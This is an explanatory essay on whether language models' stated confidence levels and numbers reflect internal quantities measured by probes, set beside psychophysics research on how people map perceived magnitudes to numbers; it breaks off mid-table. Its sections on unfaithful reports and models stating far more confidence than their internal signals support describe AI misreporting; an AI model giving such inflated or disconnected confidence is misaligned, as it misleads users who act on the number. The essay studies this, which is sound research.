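# Do a language model's stated numbers and confidence levels report its internal magnitudes?

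## What is compared when a model states a number

A language model is a computer program that continues text. When asked a question, it writes an answer, and when asked how confident it is, it also writes a number. The computation that produces this text involves internal quantities, some of which researchers can read, and these often differ from the stated number.

Suppose a model answers a factual question and states 95% confidence. A probe, which is a small statistical tool fitted to the model's internal activity, gives the answer a 60% chance of being right. Of a few hundred other answers with the same two readings, 62% are right. These figures are invented, but experiments have produced similar ones.

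The 62% is a fact about the world. The 60% is a reading of an internal magnitude, a graded quantity in the model's internal activity, in this case the chance that the answer is right. The 95% is the stated number. Encoding is the step from the world or the text to the internal magnitude, and response mapping is the step from that magnitude to the stated number. Researchers in psychophysics, the experimental study of perception, have long made the same distinction between what a person perceives and the number the person gives for it.

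A stated number may disagree with the world because of a miscalibrated internal estimate, where the encoding makes the internal magnitude wrong but the stated number may still report it correctly. If the probe in the example had read 94%, this would be the natural diagnosis. In a mapping distortion, the stated number depends on the internal magnitude, but the response mapping stretches, shifts, rounds or compresses it. In an unfaithful report, the model presents a number as a report of an internal magnitude, but something else mainly determines the number, such as the wording of the prompt or a habit of writing "95" acquired in training.

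The diagnoses predict different patterns when the questions vary in difficulty. The table below is also invented. Each cell gives the internal reading, followed by the stated number.

| Diagnosis | Answers right 30% of the time | Answers right 62% of the time | Answers right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated internal estimate | 85, stated 85 | 95, stated 95 | 99, stated 99 |
| Mapping distortion | 30, stated 85 | 60, stated 95 | 90, stated 99 |
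| Unfaithful report | 30, stated 95 | 60, stated 95 | 90, stated 95 |

In the opening case, the internal reading is close to the true rate, which is evidence against a miscalibrated internal estimate. Mapping distortion and unfaithful report are both still possible, because answers at a single level cannot show whether the stated number would have changed with the internal magnitude. Real cases can also combine these problems. For example, a model may have an inflated internal estimate and inflate it further when stating it. The comparison also assumes that the probe measures a magnitude the model uses, which needs separate evidence.

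### Who relies on the number

The largest group of people who use a model's stated confidence are those deciding whether to trust an answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users and found that they interpreted confidence percentages differently. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, some as the share of the answer that was accurate, and one as a sign that the system had already checked its work. In the same team's experiment with 5,151 US adults, participants who saw a high-confidence indicator rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, against 3.62 for those who saw a low-confidence one. This effect was small, but about the same size as the effect of whether the answer was actually correct.

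Users can seldom check such numbers against published data. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the technical reports for nine recent model families and found no figures on how well confidence matched accuracy.

The accuracy of a stated probability matters more in forecasts, because a user may act on the probability itself. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model its developers trained to predict news events. Predictions it stated at 93% were right 70% of the time, and those it stated at 75% were right 44% of the time.

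Finally, developers ask models to rate their own states. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes automated interviews in which the model rated its sentiment about its circumstances on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. The average was 4.41. In 89.8% of responses, the model also wrote that its reports were unreliable because it lacks strong introspective abilities. Such ratings can't be checked against right answers, so the stated number can only be compared with the internal magnitude.

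### How a model produces a numeral

Before a model processes any text, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or digits. Tokenizers split numerals differently; according to *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), the numeral 100 is one token in the Llama 3 models and three tokens, one per digit, in Gemma and Qwen. The model then replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu point out in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) that training sets these embeddings without reference to the values the numerals denote. Nothing in the input marks 95 as larger than 60, so the model must learn any sense of size it has from patterns in text.

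The lists pass through a stack of layers, 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 48 in Gemma 3 12B. Each layer updates the list for every token, drawing on the tokens before it. These lists are called activations, and each has several thousand entries. After the last layer, a final calculation turns the activations at the most recent token into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

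A model writes a number the same way it writes other text, by choosing among tokens. After the word "Confidence" and a colon, a model with Llama 3's tokenizer can write 95 in one step, choosing it over 90, 100 and every other token. A model with Qwen's tokenizer writes 9 and then 5. Training may have made this choice depend on an internal estimate of how likely the answer is to be right, but the procedure does not require it.

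The prompt also affects the number a model states. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) includes one prompt that asks for an integer from 0 to 100 and explains that 70 means "moderately confident". A model that followed this definition closely might write 70 for answers that are right 60% or 80% of the time, so the instructions supply part of the mapping from internal magnitude to stated number.

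Suppose a model is stating its confidence in an answer, and the token "95" has a probability of 0.4. That is the probability that the model writes "95", and it does not directly measure the chance that the answer is right. Researchers sometimes use the probabilities of all the possible numerals to get a finer rating. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, had models rate their states from 0 to 9 and averaged the ten digits, weighting each by its probability. If 7 had a probability of 0.6, 8 had 0.3 and 5 had 0.1, the rating would be 7.1, although the most probable reply would be 7.

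The probability of the answer's own tokens is a different matter, and researchers often use it as a measure of confidence. Suppose that an answer has $T$ tokens, and that $q_1$ is the probability the model gave to the first token after reading the question, $q_2$ the probability it gave to the second after the question and the first token, and so on. The probability of the whole answer is the product:

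$$P(\text{answer}) = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_T$$

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36. Longer answers get lower products, so researchers often take the $T$-th root, where $T$ is the number of tokens. Here the root is about 0.71, so adjusting for length roughly doubles the measure.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compares token probability with stated confidence and accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question. The main models tested answered between 16% and 29% of the questions correctly. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token probabilities. If token probability is a fair stand-in for the internal magnitude, at least some of these models were overconfident internally, and all of them stated more confidence than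 they had internally.

### Reading activations and changing them

A linear probe multiplies each entry in a list of activations $h$ by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

Researchers find the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ by running the model on many questions, saving the activations, marking the answers, and fitting the probe so that its score predicts the marks. The fitting does not change the language model. The researchers then test the probe on questions they did not use to fit it.

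In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) had models answer each question 50 times and trained probes to predict the share of correct attempts. In Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's score correlated with that share at 0.80, even though the prompt had not mentioned confidence. So the activations held graded information about the chance of being right. This does not show that the model uses that information when it states a confidence level, and there is evidence that models sometimes do not. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, a 2026 paper on models working through chains of steps, probes could detect that a computation was running on corrupted input, while stated confidence worked as a yes-or-no check on whether the output looked plausible, so it may be an unfaithful report.

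Steering goes beyond reading. Researchers add a direction $v$ to the activations while the model is running, with a strength $\alpha$, and see whether the output changes:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

Miao and Ungar computed a direction for confidence by subtracting the model's average activations when it stated low confidence from its average activations when it stated high confidence. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B's mean stated confidence was 45% without steering, 18% at a steering strength of −0.75, and 86% at +0.75. Steering along this direction clearly changes the stated number. But the result does not show that the direction represents the chance that the answer is right, because the researchers built it from the model's stated confidence.

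Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the directions that work best for probing also work best for steering. They studied truthfulness and sentiment in three models, comparing directions at equal side effects on unrelated text. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for probing was not the best for steering. A good probe gives less weight to directions in which examples of the same class vary widely, because that variation makes its score noisier, whereas steering worked better closer to the plain difference between the two class averages. A failed attempt to steer along a probe's direction is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use the quantity the probe measures.

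### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence levels are calibrated when they agree with frequencies: of the answers with 70% confidence, 70% are right. The usual measure of the shortfall is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compare the share of right answers in each bin, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, with the average confidence there, $\text{conf}(B_m)$:

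$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A calibration error of zero is perfect. For the group of answers in the opening case, the error is 0.33 for the stated number and 0.02 for the probe. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins, which researchers rarely justify, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain.

Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of how high or low the numbers are. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Sarfati and colleagues explain it as a bet that, of one right and one wrong answer drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of these bets won, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

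Take two models that each give ten answers, six right and four wrong.

| | Confidence in the six right answers (%) | Confidence in the four wrong answers (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 for all | 60 for all | 0 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 99, 99, 98, 97, 97, 95 | 96, 94, 92, 90 | 0.36 | 0.96 |

Model A's stated confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless for picking out its errors. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy always brings ECE to zero. Model B has a calibration error of 0.36 because its average confidence is 95.7% and its accuracy is 60%. But of the 24 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, it ranks only one in the wrong order, with the right answer at 95 and the wrong answer at 96. Model A is therefore better for someone who must act on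 the number as a probability, while Model B is more useful if there is time to double-check four answers out of ten.

The distinction matters for the diagnoses because AUROC depends only on order. A response mapping that turns internal values of 30, 60 and 90 into stated values of 85, 95 and 99 badly harms calibration but doesn't change discrimination. Coarse rounding, however, loses some of the ranking because it turns distinct values into ties.

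Eternis-Forecaster 8B shows the pattern that an order-preserving distortion would produce. Sarfati and colleagues found nearly equal AUROC for their probe (0.756) and the stated probabilities (0.758), but the probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093. Part of that calibration advantage is expected, because they fitted the probe to actual outcomes. Equal AUROC also doesn't prove that the two signals share a source, since it depends on how many pairs a signal orders correctly, not on which ones. In GLM-4.5-Air, another model they tested, the stated probabilities also ranked answers less well than the probe, with an AUROC of 0.691 against 0.783. A distortion that only stretched or shifted the probe's values could not have caused that loss.

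## How psychophysics separates a magnitude from the number used to report it

In *Symbols and quantities in parietal cortex*, Dehaene (2007) reports that people who glimpse 100 or even 200 dots commonly say "fifty". The dots may have looked fewer than they were, or they may have looked like 100 dots and the person chose too small a number to describe them. Researchers in psychophysics have long tried to tell these explanations apart, starting with tasks in which nobody has to state a number.

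### Weber, Fechner and Stevens

In the 1830s the German physiologist Ernst Weber studied how much heavier one weight must be than another before a person notices the difference. It turned out to be a roughly constant proportion of the weight, and the same rule holds approximately for many other stimuli:

$$\frac{\Delta I}{I} = k$$

Here $I$ is the size of the stimulus, $\Delta I$ is the smallest change that a person reliably notices, and $k$ is the Weber fraction. For adults judging numbers of dots, Dehaene puts the fraction at about 0.15 to 0.20. With a fraction of 0.17, a person can just tell 30 dots from 35, and 100 dots from about 117.

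Gustav Fechner turned this rule into a scale of sensation in 1860. He assumed that every just noticeable step feels equally large, so that going from 30 dots to 35 is the same increase in sensation as going from 100 to 117. Adding up such steps gives a logarithm:

$$S = c \ln\frac{I}{I_0}$$

$S$ is the strength of the sensation, $I_0$ is the weakest stimulus that a person can detect, and $c$ sets the unit. Each doubling of the stimulus adds the same amount of sensation, so going from 10 dots to 20 adds as much as going from 50 to 100.

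Fechner built this scale from discrimination, meaning the ability to tell two stimuli apart. In the 1950s the American psychologist S. S. Stevens asked people for numbers directly, and found that their answers followed a power law:

$$R = \lambda I^{\beta}$$

$R$ is the stated number, and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. With an exponent $\beta$ of 0.8, doubling the stimulus multiplies the answer by about 1.74. Under Fechner's law, doubling the stimulus would instead add a fixed amount to the answer. As Kopiske and Franz (2018) point out in *Comparing Symbolic and Nonsymbolic Number Lines*, the two curves are often hard to tell apart unless the experiment covers a wide range of numbers.

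### Why stated numbers cannot identify the two steps

Stevens treated people's numbers as measurements of sensation. But a person who states a number has to encode the stimulus and then choose a number for the result. With $x$ for the stimulus, $f$ for the encoding, $\varepsilon$ for random noise in the internal magnitude and $g$ for the response mapping, the stated number is:

$$R = g\bigl(f(x) + \varepsilon\bigr)$$

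Two imaginary people can give the same typical answers even though their internal codes differ. One has a logarithmic code, $f(x) = \ln x$, and an exponential response mapping, $g(m) = e^m$, which undoes the logarithm. The other has a linear code and a linear mapping, so the internal magnitude for 30 dots is 30 and the answer is 30. The ranges in the table show one standard deviation of noise on either side. The noise is a constant 0.17 in the logarithmic code and 17% of the magnitude in the linear code.

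| Dots | Magnitude in the log code | Stated number | Magnitude in the linear code | Stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.30 | 10 (8 to 12) | 10 | 10 (8 to 12) |
| 30 | 3.40 | 30 (25 to 36) | 30 | 30 (25 to 35) |
| 100 | 4.61 | 100 (84 to 119) | 100 | 100 (83 to 117) |

The two people's answers look almost the same. With several hundred answers, researchers might notice that the first person's are slightly skewed towards high numbers, but they can't infer the code from this because they don't know in advance whether the internal noise is symmetrical. They also don't know in advance whether the noise is constant in both codes. If they knew it was, they could identify the person with the logarithmic code, because only that person's answers would become more spread out as the number of dots increased.

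The difficulty is not peculiar to logarithms. Any increasing function $h$ can transform the internal magnitude, provided that the response mapping begins by undoing it:

$$g\bigl(f(x)+\varepsilon\bigr) = g\Bigl(h^{-1}\bigl(h(f(x)+\varepsilon)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Stated numbers therefore depend on both the encoding and the response mapping, and many different pairs of the two produce the same numbers. Fechner and Stevens could thus both have been right. If the encoding is $m = \ln x$ and the response mapping is $\lambda e^{\beta m}$, the stated numbers equal $\lambda x^{\beta}$, which is Stevens's law, although the sensation follows Fechner's.

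Discrimination tasks avoid the response mapping for numbers. To choose the larger of two arrays, a person compares two internal magnitudes and never has to find a numeral for either. In Dehaene's version of the logarithmic code, with noise $w$ on each magnitude, the chance of choosing correctly between $n_1$ dots and a larger array of $n_2$ is:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(n_2/n_1)}{\sqrt{2}\,w}\right)$$

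$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula gives 74% for 30 dots against 35, with $w$ at 0.17. This percentage is the same statistic as AUROC, with larger and smaller arrays in place of right and wrong answers.

If the noise belongs to the internal magnitude, different discrimination tasks should yield the same $w$, and they do in data Dehaene cites. Adults compared arrays with a reference of 16 or 32 dots. The best-fitting $w$ was 0.174 when they said whether an array was larger or smaller, and 0.170 when they said whether it was the same or different. But discrimination tasks show how far apart two magnitudes are only relative to the noise, so a logarithmic code with constant noise and a linear code with noise that grows in proportion to the magnitude predict almost identical choices, as Dehaene acknowledges.

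The spread of people's stated numbers is a less direct guide to internal noise, because it also depends on how they map magnitudes to numbers. *Do estimates of numerosity really adhere to Weber's law?* re-examines an experiment in which adults could answer only with round numbers from 10 to 80. The spread of the answers, relative to their mean, rose and then fell across the range, at least partly because no answer could be below 10 or above 80. The mapping may also change during an experiment. *Slow drift of individuals' magnitude-to-number mapping* (Vul, Barner and Sullivan, 2013) separates this drift from perceptual noise, which is usually taken to explain the whole spread.

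### The response grid

Changing the response mapping while leaving the encoding alone would show what each contributes. In 2008, Véronique Izard and Stanislas Dehaene did this with dots and proposed an explicit model of the mapping, which they called a response grid.

In the model, an array of $n$ dots activates a point on an internal number line. The point varies around $\ln n$ from one occasion to the next. Number words divide the line into a grid of segments, and the person says the word whose segment contains the point. In an accurate grid, the border between two neighbouring words is halfway between them on the logarithmic scale, so if the person uses only round numbers, the border between "twenty" and "thirty" is at $\sqrt{20 \times 30}$, or about 24.5 dots.

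Most people's grids are inaccurate. Izard and Dehaene assumed that a person stretches the whole grid by a factor $a$ and shifts it by an amount $b$, so that the word for the number $r$, which belongs at $\ln r$, is actually at:

$$a \ln r + b$$

The person chooses the word nearest to the internal magnitude. Apart from a small correction for noise, the typical answer is then:

$$R \approx e^{-b/a}\, n^{1/a}$$

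This is a power law with an exponent of $1/a$. If the stretch $a$ is more than 1, answers grow more slowly than the number of dots, which is why people underestimate large arrays.

Suppose a person has a stretch of 1.25, and so an exponent of 0.8, and calls 30 dots 25. The multiplier $e^{-b/a}$ is then $25 / 30^{0.8}$, or about 1.65. An experimenter shows the person 30 dots and says there are 30. If the person shifts the grid in response without changing the stretch, the multiplier rises to about 1.97, and every answer goes up by a fifth.

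| Dots | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10 | about 12 |
| 30 | 25 | 30 |
| 100 | about 65 | about 79 |

The correction improves the answers for 30 and 100 dots but slightly worsens the one for 10, and it does not affect discrimination. With internal noise of 0.17, the person picks 35 dots over 30 in 74% of trials both before and after the correction, because it changes neither the two internal magnitudes nor the noise.

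*Malleability of mappings between Arabic numerals and approximate quantities* (Yeo, Wilkey and Price, 2019) describes an experiment in which Izard and Dehaene showed adults a set of dots labelled "30" and then asked them to estimate arrays of 9 to 100 dots. The labelled set actually contained 25, 30 or 39 dots. People who had seen 25 dots labelled "30" gave higher estimates across the whole range, and people who had seen 39 gave lower ones. The label had no effect on the Weber fraction. This is good evidence that the label changed the response mapping and not the encoding, since a change in how the dots looked would probably have affected how well people could tell them apart.

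Accurate labels had large effects too. Dehaene reports that all of Izard's participants severely underestimated the number of dots at first, and that a single correct example made their answers nearly proportional to the true number. The fitted values of both $a$ and $b$ changed. A shift alone could not have produced this result, because it leaves the exponent unchanged.

Some of the results fit the model less well. Each participant completed two sessions with different labelled sets. Those who saw the smaller set first lowered their estimates in the second session, as the model predicts, but those who saw the larger set first did not raise theirs. Participants also reported adjusting their answers deliberately, sometimes with rough arithmetic. So the response mapping is not purely automatic, and memory of earlier instructions can affect it.

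### Does the whole mapping move together?

In 2013 Jessica Sullivan and David Barner found that people will recalibrate their estimates without seeing a labelled set. After a first round of estimates, they told participants that the largest array in the next round would have 75, 375 or 750 dots. The largest actually had 350 in every case. According to Yeo and colleagues, mean estimates reached about 220 in the first round. In the second, they reached about 260 among people told 750 and only about 170 among people told 375. Being told 375 made people's estimates less accurate even though it was close to the true maximum.

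These suggestions had much less influence on estimates for 8 and 12 dots. Sullivan and Barner explained this by distinguishing two ways people connect numbers to magnitudes. In associative mapping, a person links a particular numeral to a particular magnitude after seeing them together many times, as with "five" and five objects. These links are hard to recalibrate. In structural mapping, a person infers most of the links from a few, using the fact that number words and magnitudes come in the same order. A new label for one magnitude therefore changes the labels for the others.

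*Inference and Association in Children's Early Numerical Estimation* (Sullivan and Barner, 2014) studied the same mechanisms in children. *Probing the mechanisms underlying numerosity-to-numeral mappings and their relation to math competence* (Yeo and Price, 2020) found that associative mappings seem to extend to numbers up to about 6 in children aged five to seven and up to about 12 in adults. These are group figures, and individuals differ a great deal.

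Yeo and colleagues looked at those individuals more closely. They had 71 students estimate 15 different numbers of dots, from 8 to 350, with 18 trials for each. They then told the students that the largest set would be 750 and repeated the task. The group results matched Sullivan and Barner's, with estimates shifting for every number from 12 upwards but not for 8. But of the 55 students who responded to the instruction according to two different analyses, 82% had gaps in the effect. For example, a student's estimates might change for 240, 300 and 350 dots but not for 275.

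Some of these gaps must be due to chance. If students' estimates really changed at ten numbers, and each statistical test had a 90% chance of detecting a change, the tests would detect all ten changes in only 35% of students. Yeo and colleagues therefore also calculated Bayes factors, which can distinguish evidence of no change from a lack of evidence, and concluded that noise did not explain all the gaps.

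Yeo and Price's sparse sample of numbers might still have hidden a smoother pattern, so they tested every number from 5 to 35 on 57 students. This time they gave the students false feedback on larger arrays, telling them that 45 dots were 60, 60 were 80 and 75 were 100. Gaps were again typical. Yeo and Price suggest that people construct their answers from trial to trial using several strategies, such as counting one cluster and judging how many similar clusters there are. If so, a single smooth function $g$ may describe the average of many answers well without describing how people produce each answer.

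### Do positions on a line reveal a logarithmic code?

A person can also report a magnitude without a numeral, by marking a position on a line, such as one that runs from 0 to 100. Many researchers have hoped that this would show the internal scale more directly than numerals do. Dotan and Dehaene argue in *On the origins of logarithmic number to position mapping* (2016) that a person has to convert a written number into an internal quantity to place it on the line, so where and how they point can reveal something about that quantity.

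The best-known evidence of this kind comes from the Mundurucu, an Amazonian people whose language has few number words. In 2008, Dehaene, Izard and colleagues reported that Mundurucu adults and children placed small numbers far apart on a line and larger ones close together, roughly as expected from a logarithmic code. Western adults spaced numerals almost evenly.

Jessica Cantlon and colleagues objected that a linear code could produce the same curve. As Kopiske and Franz explain it, the argument requires noise that grows with the number and a line that ends. Suppose the noise is 20% of the number on a line from 0 to 100. Placements for 30 then have a standard deviation of 6 and almost never reach the end. Placements for 90 have a standard deviation of 18, so about 29% of them would go past 100 if the line continued. If the person marks all of these at 100, the average placement for 90 is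 about 87. The upper part of the line then looks compressed even though the internal scale is linear.

Dehaene, Izard and colleagues (2009) acknowledged in *Response to Comment on "Log or Linear?"* that the Mundurucu's performance might be an example of a more general competence. To the extent that it is, the placements depend on how people relate quantities to space as well as on how they encode number.

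The line itself can also shape the answers in other ways. Hilary Barth and Annie Paladino argued in 2011 that people judge proportions, comparing each number with both ends of the line. Ebersbach, Luwel and Verschaffel (2013), in *Comparing apples and pears in studies on magnitude estimations*, note that some experimenters also showed participants where 50 belongs. Placements may then be fairly accurate near all three reference points and less accurate between them, so a curve with several bends will fit best. *Fast or Slow?* likewise suggests that a logarithmic pattern on a line from 0 to 100 may depend on the 100 at the end, and need not mean that people mentally compress numbers near 100.

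Dale Cohen and Daniel Blanc-Goldhammer tried to avoid these effects by letting participants go beyond the end of the line. People then judge how many times larger one quantity is than another, without an upper limit to guide or restrict them. Ebersbach and colleagues expect answers to vary more for larger numbers only in tasks without an upper limit, because a limit lets people adjust their large estimates.

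The most recent review, *Varieties of Number-Line Estimation* by Qin, Kim and Opfer (2024), finds that the competing accounts emerged from different variants of the task. It favours the theory, which Opfer has long supported, that placements change from logarithmic to linear. Researchers have seen this change mainly as children grow older and learn larger numbers. Even if the theory describes the placements best, it doesn't settle whether the encoding changes or people learn to use the line better.

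Brain measurements have not settled the dispute either. Dehaene describes an experiment in which adults watched arrays of 16 or 32 dots until the response in a region of the parietal cortex declined, and then occasionally saw an array with a different number of dots. How much the response recovered depended on the ratio between the old and new numbers, and the curve was symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. The psychologist Randy Gallistel has argued that no behavioural or neural data can distinguish a logarithmic code from a linear one with noise that grows with the number, because a system that reads a linear scale as well as possible would show the same pattern. Dehaene replies that there is no good reason to assume a linear scale behind the measured logarithmic one, and that the logarithmic description is more compact.

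### Changing both the stimulus and the response

In five experiments with 66 participants, Kopiske and Franz varied the stimulus and the response separately. People saw either written numbers or clouds of dots, and answered by moving a mark along a bar or by typing a number. If the curve in people's estimates comes from turning a magnitude into a numeral, it should disappear when they answer with the bar. If it comes from encoding dots, it should appear with both types of answer, but only for dots.

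The results favoured encoding. In a pilot with six people, placements of written numbers from 1 to 200 were almost perfectly linear, so the bar did not introduce a curve. Estimates of dots mostly followed a power law, whichever way people gave them. The previous trial influenced an answer only when both stimuli were of the same type. An influence from a response step shared by dots and written numbers should have carried over from one to the other.

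This is hard to reconcile with the response-grid explanation, in which the curve comes from the choice of a response. Kopiske and Franz also found that accurate feedback helped only temporarily and did not make answers to dots linear, whereas one correct label had been enough for Izard's participants. The experiments may partly concern different things. When a false label raises or lowers every estimate, it shows that the response mapping controls their general level. When the curve remains after the type of response changes, it suggests that the curve comes from the encoding, although it could also come from a later step that both kinds of response share, such as judging each array against the expected range.

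Reversing the task provides another check. *Unbounded number line estimation as a measure of numerical estimation* describes a study by Virginie Crollen and colleagues in which people underestimated the number of dots in an array, but made the array too large when they adjusted it to match a written number. A single mapping from dots to numbers can explain both errors. The person in the earlier example, who calls 100 dots about 65, needs about 170 dots before an array looks like "100".

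People in Crollen's study reproduced quantities fairly accurately when they did not use numerals. This suggests that the link between dots and numerals causes much of the bias. It does not show that the encoding is linear, because any compression would affect the original and the copy alike and cancel out.

The choice of task can greatly affect how accurately people report a magnitude. *Task Constraints Affect Mapping From Approximate Number System Estimates to Symbolic Numbers* compared three formats and found that free estimates of dot arrays were the least accurate, with people considerably underestimating the number of dots. Ebersbach and colleagues question whether estimates are suitable for studying internal magnitudes at all, because people's strategies affect them so much. That seems too pessimistic when researchers can combine several tasks, but it is a fair warning about drawing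 conclusions from only one.

### How random error can look like overconfidence

When people state a probability, the internal magnitude is their sense of how likely an answer is to be right. It may be perfectly calibrated and still lead to stated numbers that look overconfident. All that is needed is some random error $\eta$ in the report:

$$R = g(m) + \eta$$

*Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) shows that random error can produce two seemingly contradictory findings from the same set of answers. Researchers studying how people revise their opinions had grouped judgments by the objective probability and found that the stated probabilities were too moderate. Researchers studying calibration had grouped judgments by the stated probability and found that the stated probabilities were too extreme.

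Suppose a person whose internal confidence is perfectly calibrated answers 800 questions. The person sometimes reports a neighbouring confidence level by mistake, equally often for right and wrong answers. When the internal level is the middle one, half of the reports are one level off, equally often too high and too low. At the top and bottom levels, a quarter are one level off, towards the middle.

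| Internal magnitude | Stated as 60% | Stated as 75% | Stated as 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (200 answers) | 150, of which 90 right | 50, of which 30 right | 0 |
| 75% (400 answers) | 100, of which 75 right | 200, of which 150 right | 100, of which 75 right |
| 90% (200 answers) | 0 | 50, of which 45 right | 150, of which 135 right |
| All 800 answers | 250, of which 165 right (66%) | 300, of which 225 right (75%) | 250, of which 210 right (84%) |

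Answers stated at 90% are right only 84% of the time, which looks like overconfidence. This happens because the group includes 100 answers with an internal magnitude of 75% and none with one above 90%. At the other end, answers stated at 60% are right 66% of the time. When the answers are grouped by internal magnitude instead, those with a 90% chance of being right have an average stated confidence of 86%, which looks like underconfidence. Over all 800 answers, average stated confidence and accuracy are both 75%.

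This is regression to the mean. If the internal magnitudes and the errors both roughly follow bell curves, and the person has no other bias, the expected accuracy of answers stated at $R$ is:

$$\mu + \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_\eta^2}\,(R - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average confidence, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_\eta$ are the standard deviations of the internal magnitudes and the errors. If $\mu$ is 75%, $\sigma_m$ is 10 points and $\sigma_\eta$ is 5 points, answers given with 95% confidence should be right about 91% of the time. If $\sigma_\eta$ is 10 points instead, this falls to 85%.

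Researchers dispute how much real overconfidence random error explains. In typical experiments, people who state 90% are right 70% to 80% of the time, a larger gap than the one in the table. Harvey (1997) objects that those who attribute overconfidence to random error seem to use the word for something quite different from what psychologists had set out to explain. The example shows the difference, because its stated numbers are too extreme at both ends even though their average is exactly right. Random error of this kind cannot explain an average confidence well above the overall accuracy.

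Researchers can estimate the error by asking the same questions twice. If the internal magnitude stays the same and the person doesn't just repeat the first answer from memory, differences between the two reports reflect the error, and the formula then gives the apparent overconfidence to expect from it. But asking twice doesn't show where the error arises. The same table would result if the slips occurred during encoding and the person then reported each internal magnitude exactly. An answer stated at 90% would then have an internal magnitude of 90% but an 84% chance of being right, so the internal estimate would be miscalibrated and the response mapping would be accurate.

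## Choosing a measure of the internal magnitude

Psychologists have to infer a person's internal magnitudes from behaviour, but researchers studying a language model can also compute candidate measures directly. At least five measures of internal confidence are in use, and they can differ so much that the choice of measure determines whether a model's stated confidence appears to report its internal confidence.

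### Five candidates

The token probability of the answer can be computed from the model's output alone. Researchers often use the average logarithm of the token probabilities instead of their product or its root, and this average ranks answers exactly as the root does. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, applied this measure to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On trivia questions, it separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.85. Cacioli still calls it a measure of fluency, because it also reflects how predictable the wording is. For example, when asked who the first US president was, a model may put nearly all its probability on one person but split it between "Washington" and "George Washington".

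That problem mostly disappears when the answer is a single letter. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that the largest models they tested gave well-calibrated probabilities to lettered options, as long as the models saw the options before choosing.

The same team introduced a second measure, P(True). Researchers show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability of "true" from the output. P(True) was well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples and less so without them. A related measure, P(IK), for "I know", is the model's estimate, made before it answers, of the probability that it will answer correctly.

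The third candidate is agreement among repeated samples. The software draws perhaps ten answers to the same question and counts how many agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, refined this by grouping answers that mean the same thing, however they are worded. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the semantic entropy is:

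$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, while ten that split by meaning into groups of six, three and one have an entropy of about 0.90. The measure is meant to detect arbitrary errors, which change from sample to sample. It misses a mistake that the model makes every time, because those answers all have the same meaning and so their entropy is 0.

A correctness probe reads the activations instead, and its target is whether each answer is right. Researchers usually fit it in the logistic form that *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses:

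$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the probe's score into a number between 0 and 1.

The last candidate is a probe trained to predict the model's stated confidence instead of its accuracy. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) fits both kinds of probe to the same activations. Miao and Ungar also fit both kinds, in Qwen2.5 7B. Their probes explained 85% of the variation in stated confidence on test questions, but only 55% of the variation in accuracy. The two sets of weights were almost perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04, and Miao and Ungar infer that the model keeps the two quantities apart. This is suggestive, but probes with perpendicular weights can still give correlated readings if the activations they rely on vary together. Miao and Ungar also took the activations for the two probes from different prompts, one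 asking for an answer and the other for a confidence level.

The invented readings below show how the candidate measures can conflict. A model wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia and correctly explains that the Moon's gravity is the main cause of tides. It states 95% confidence in both answers.

| Measure | "Sydney" (wrong) | Cause of tides (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the answer | 0.85 | 0.12 |
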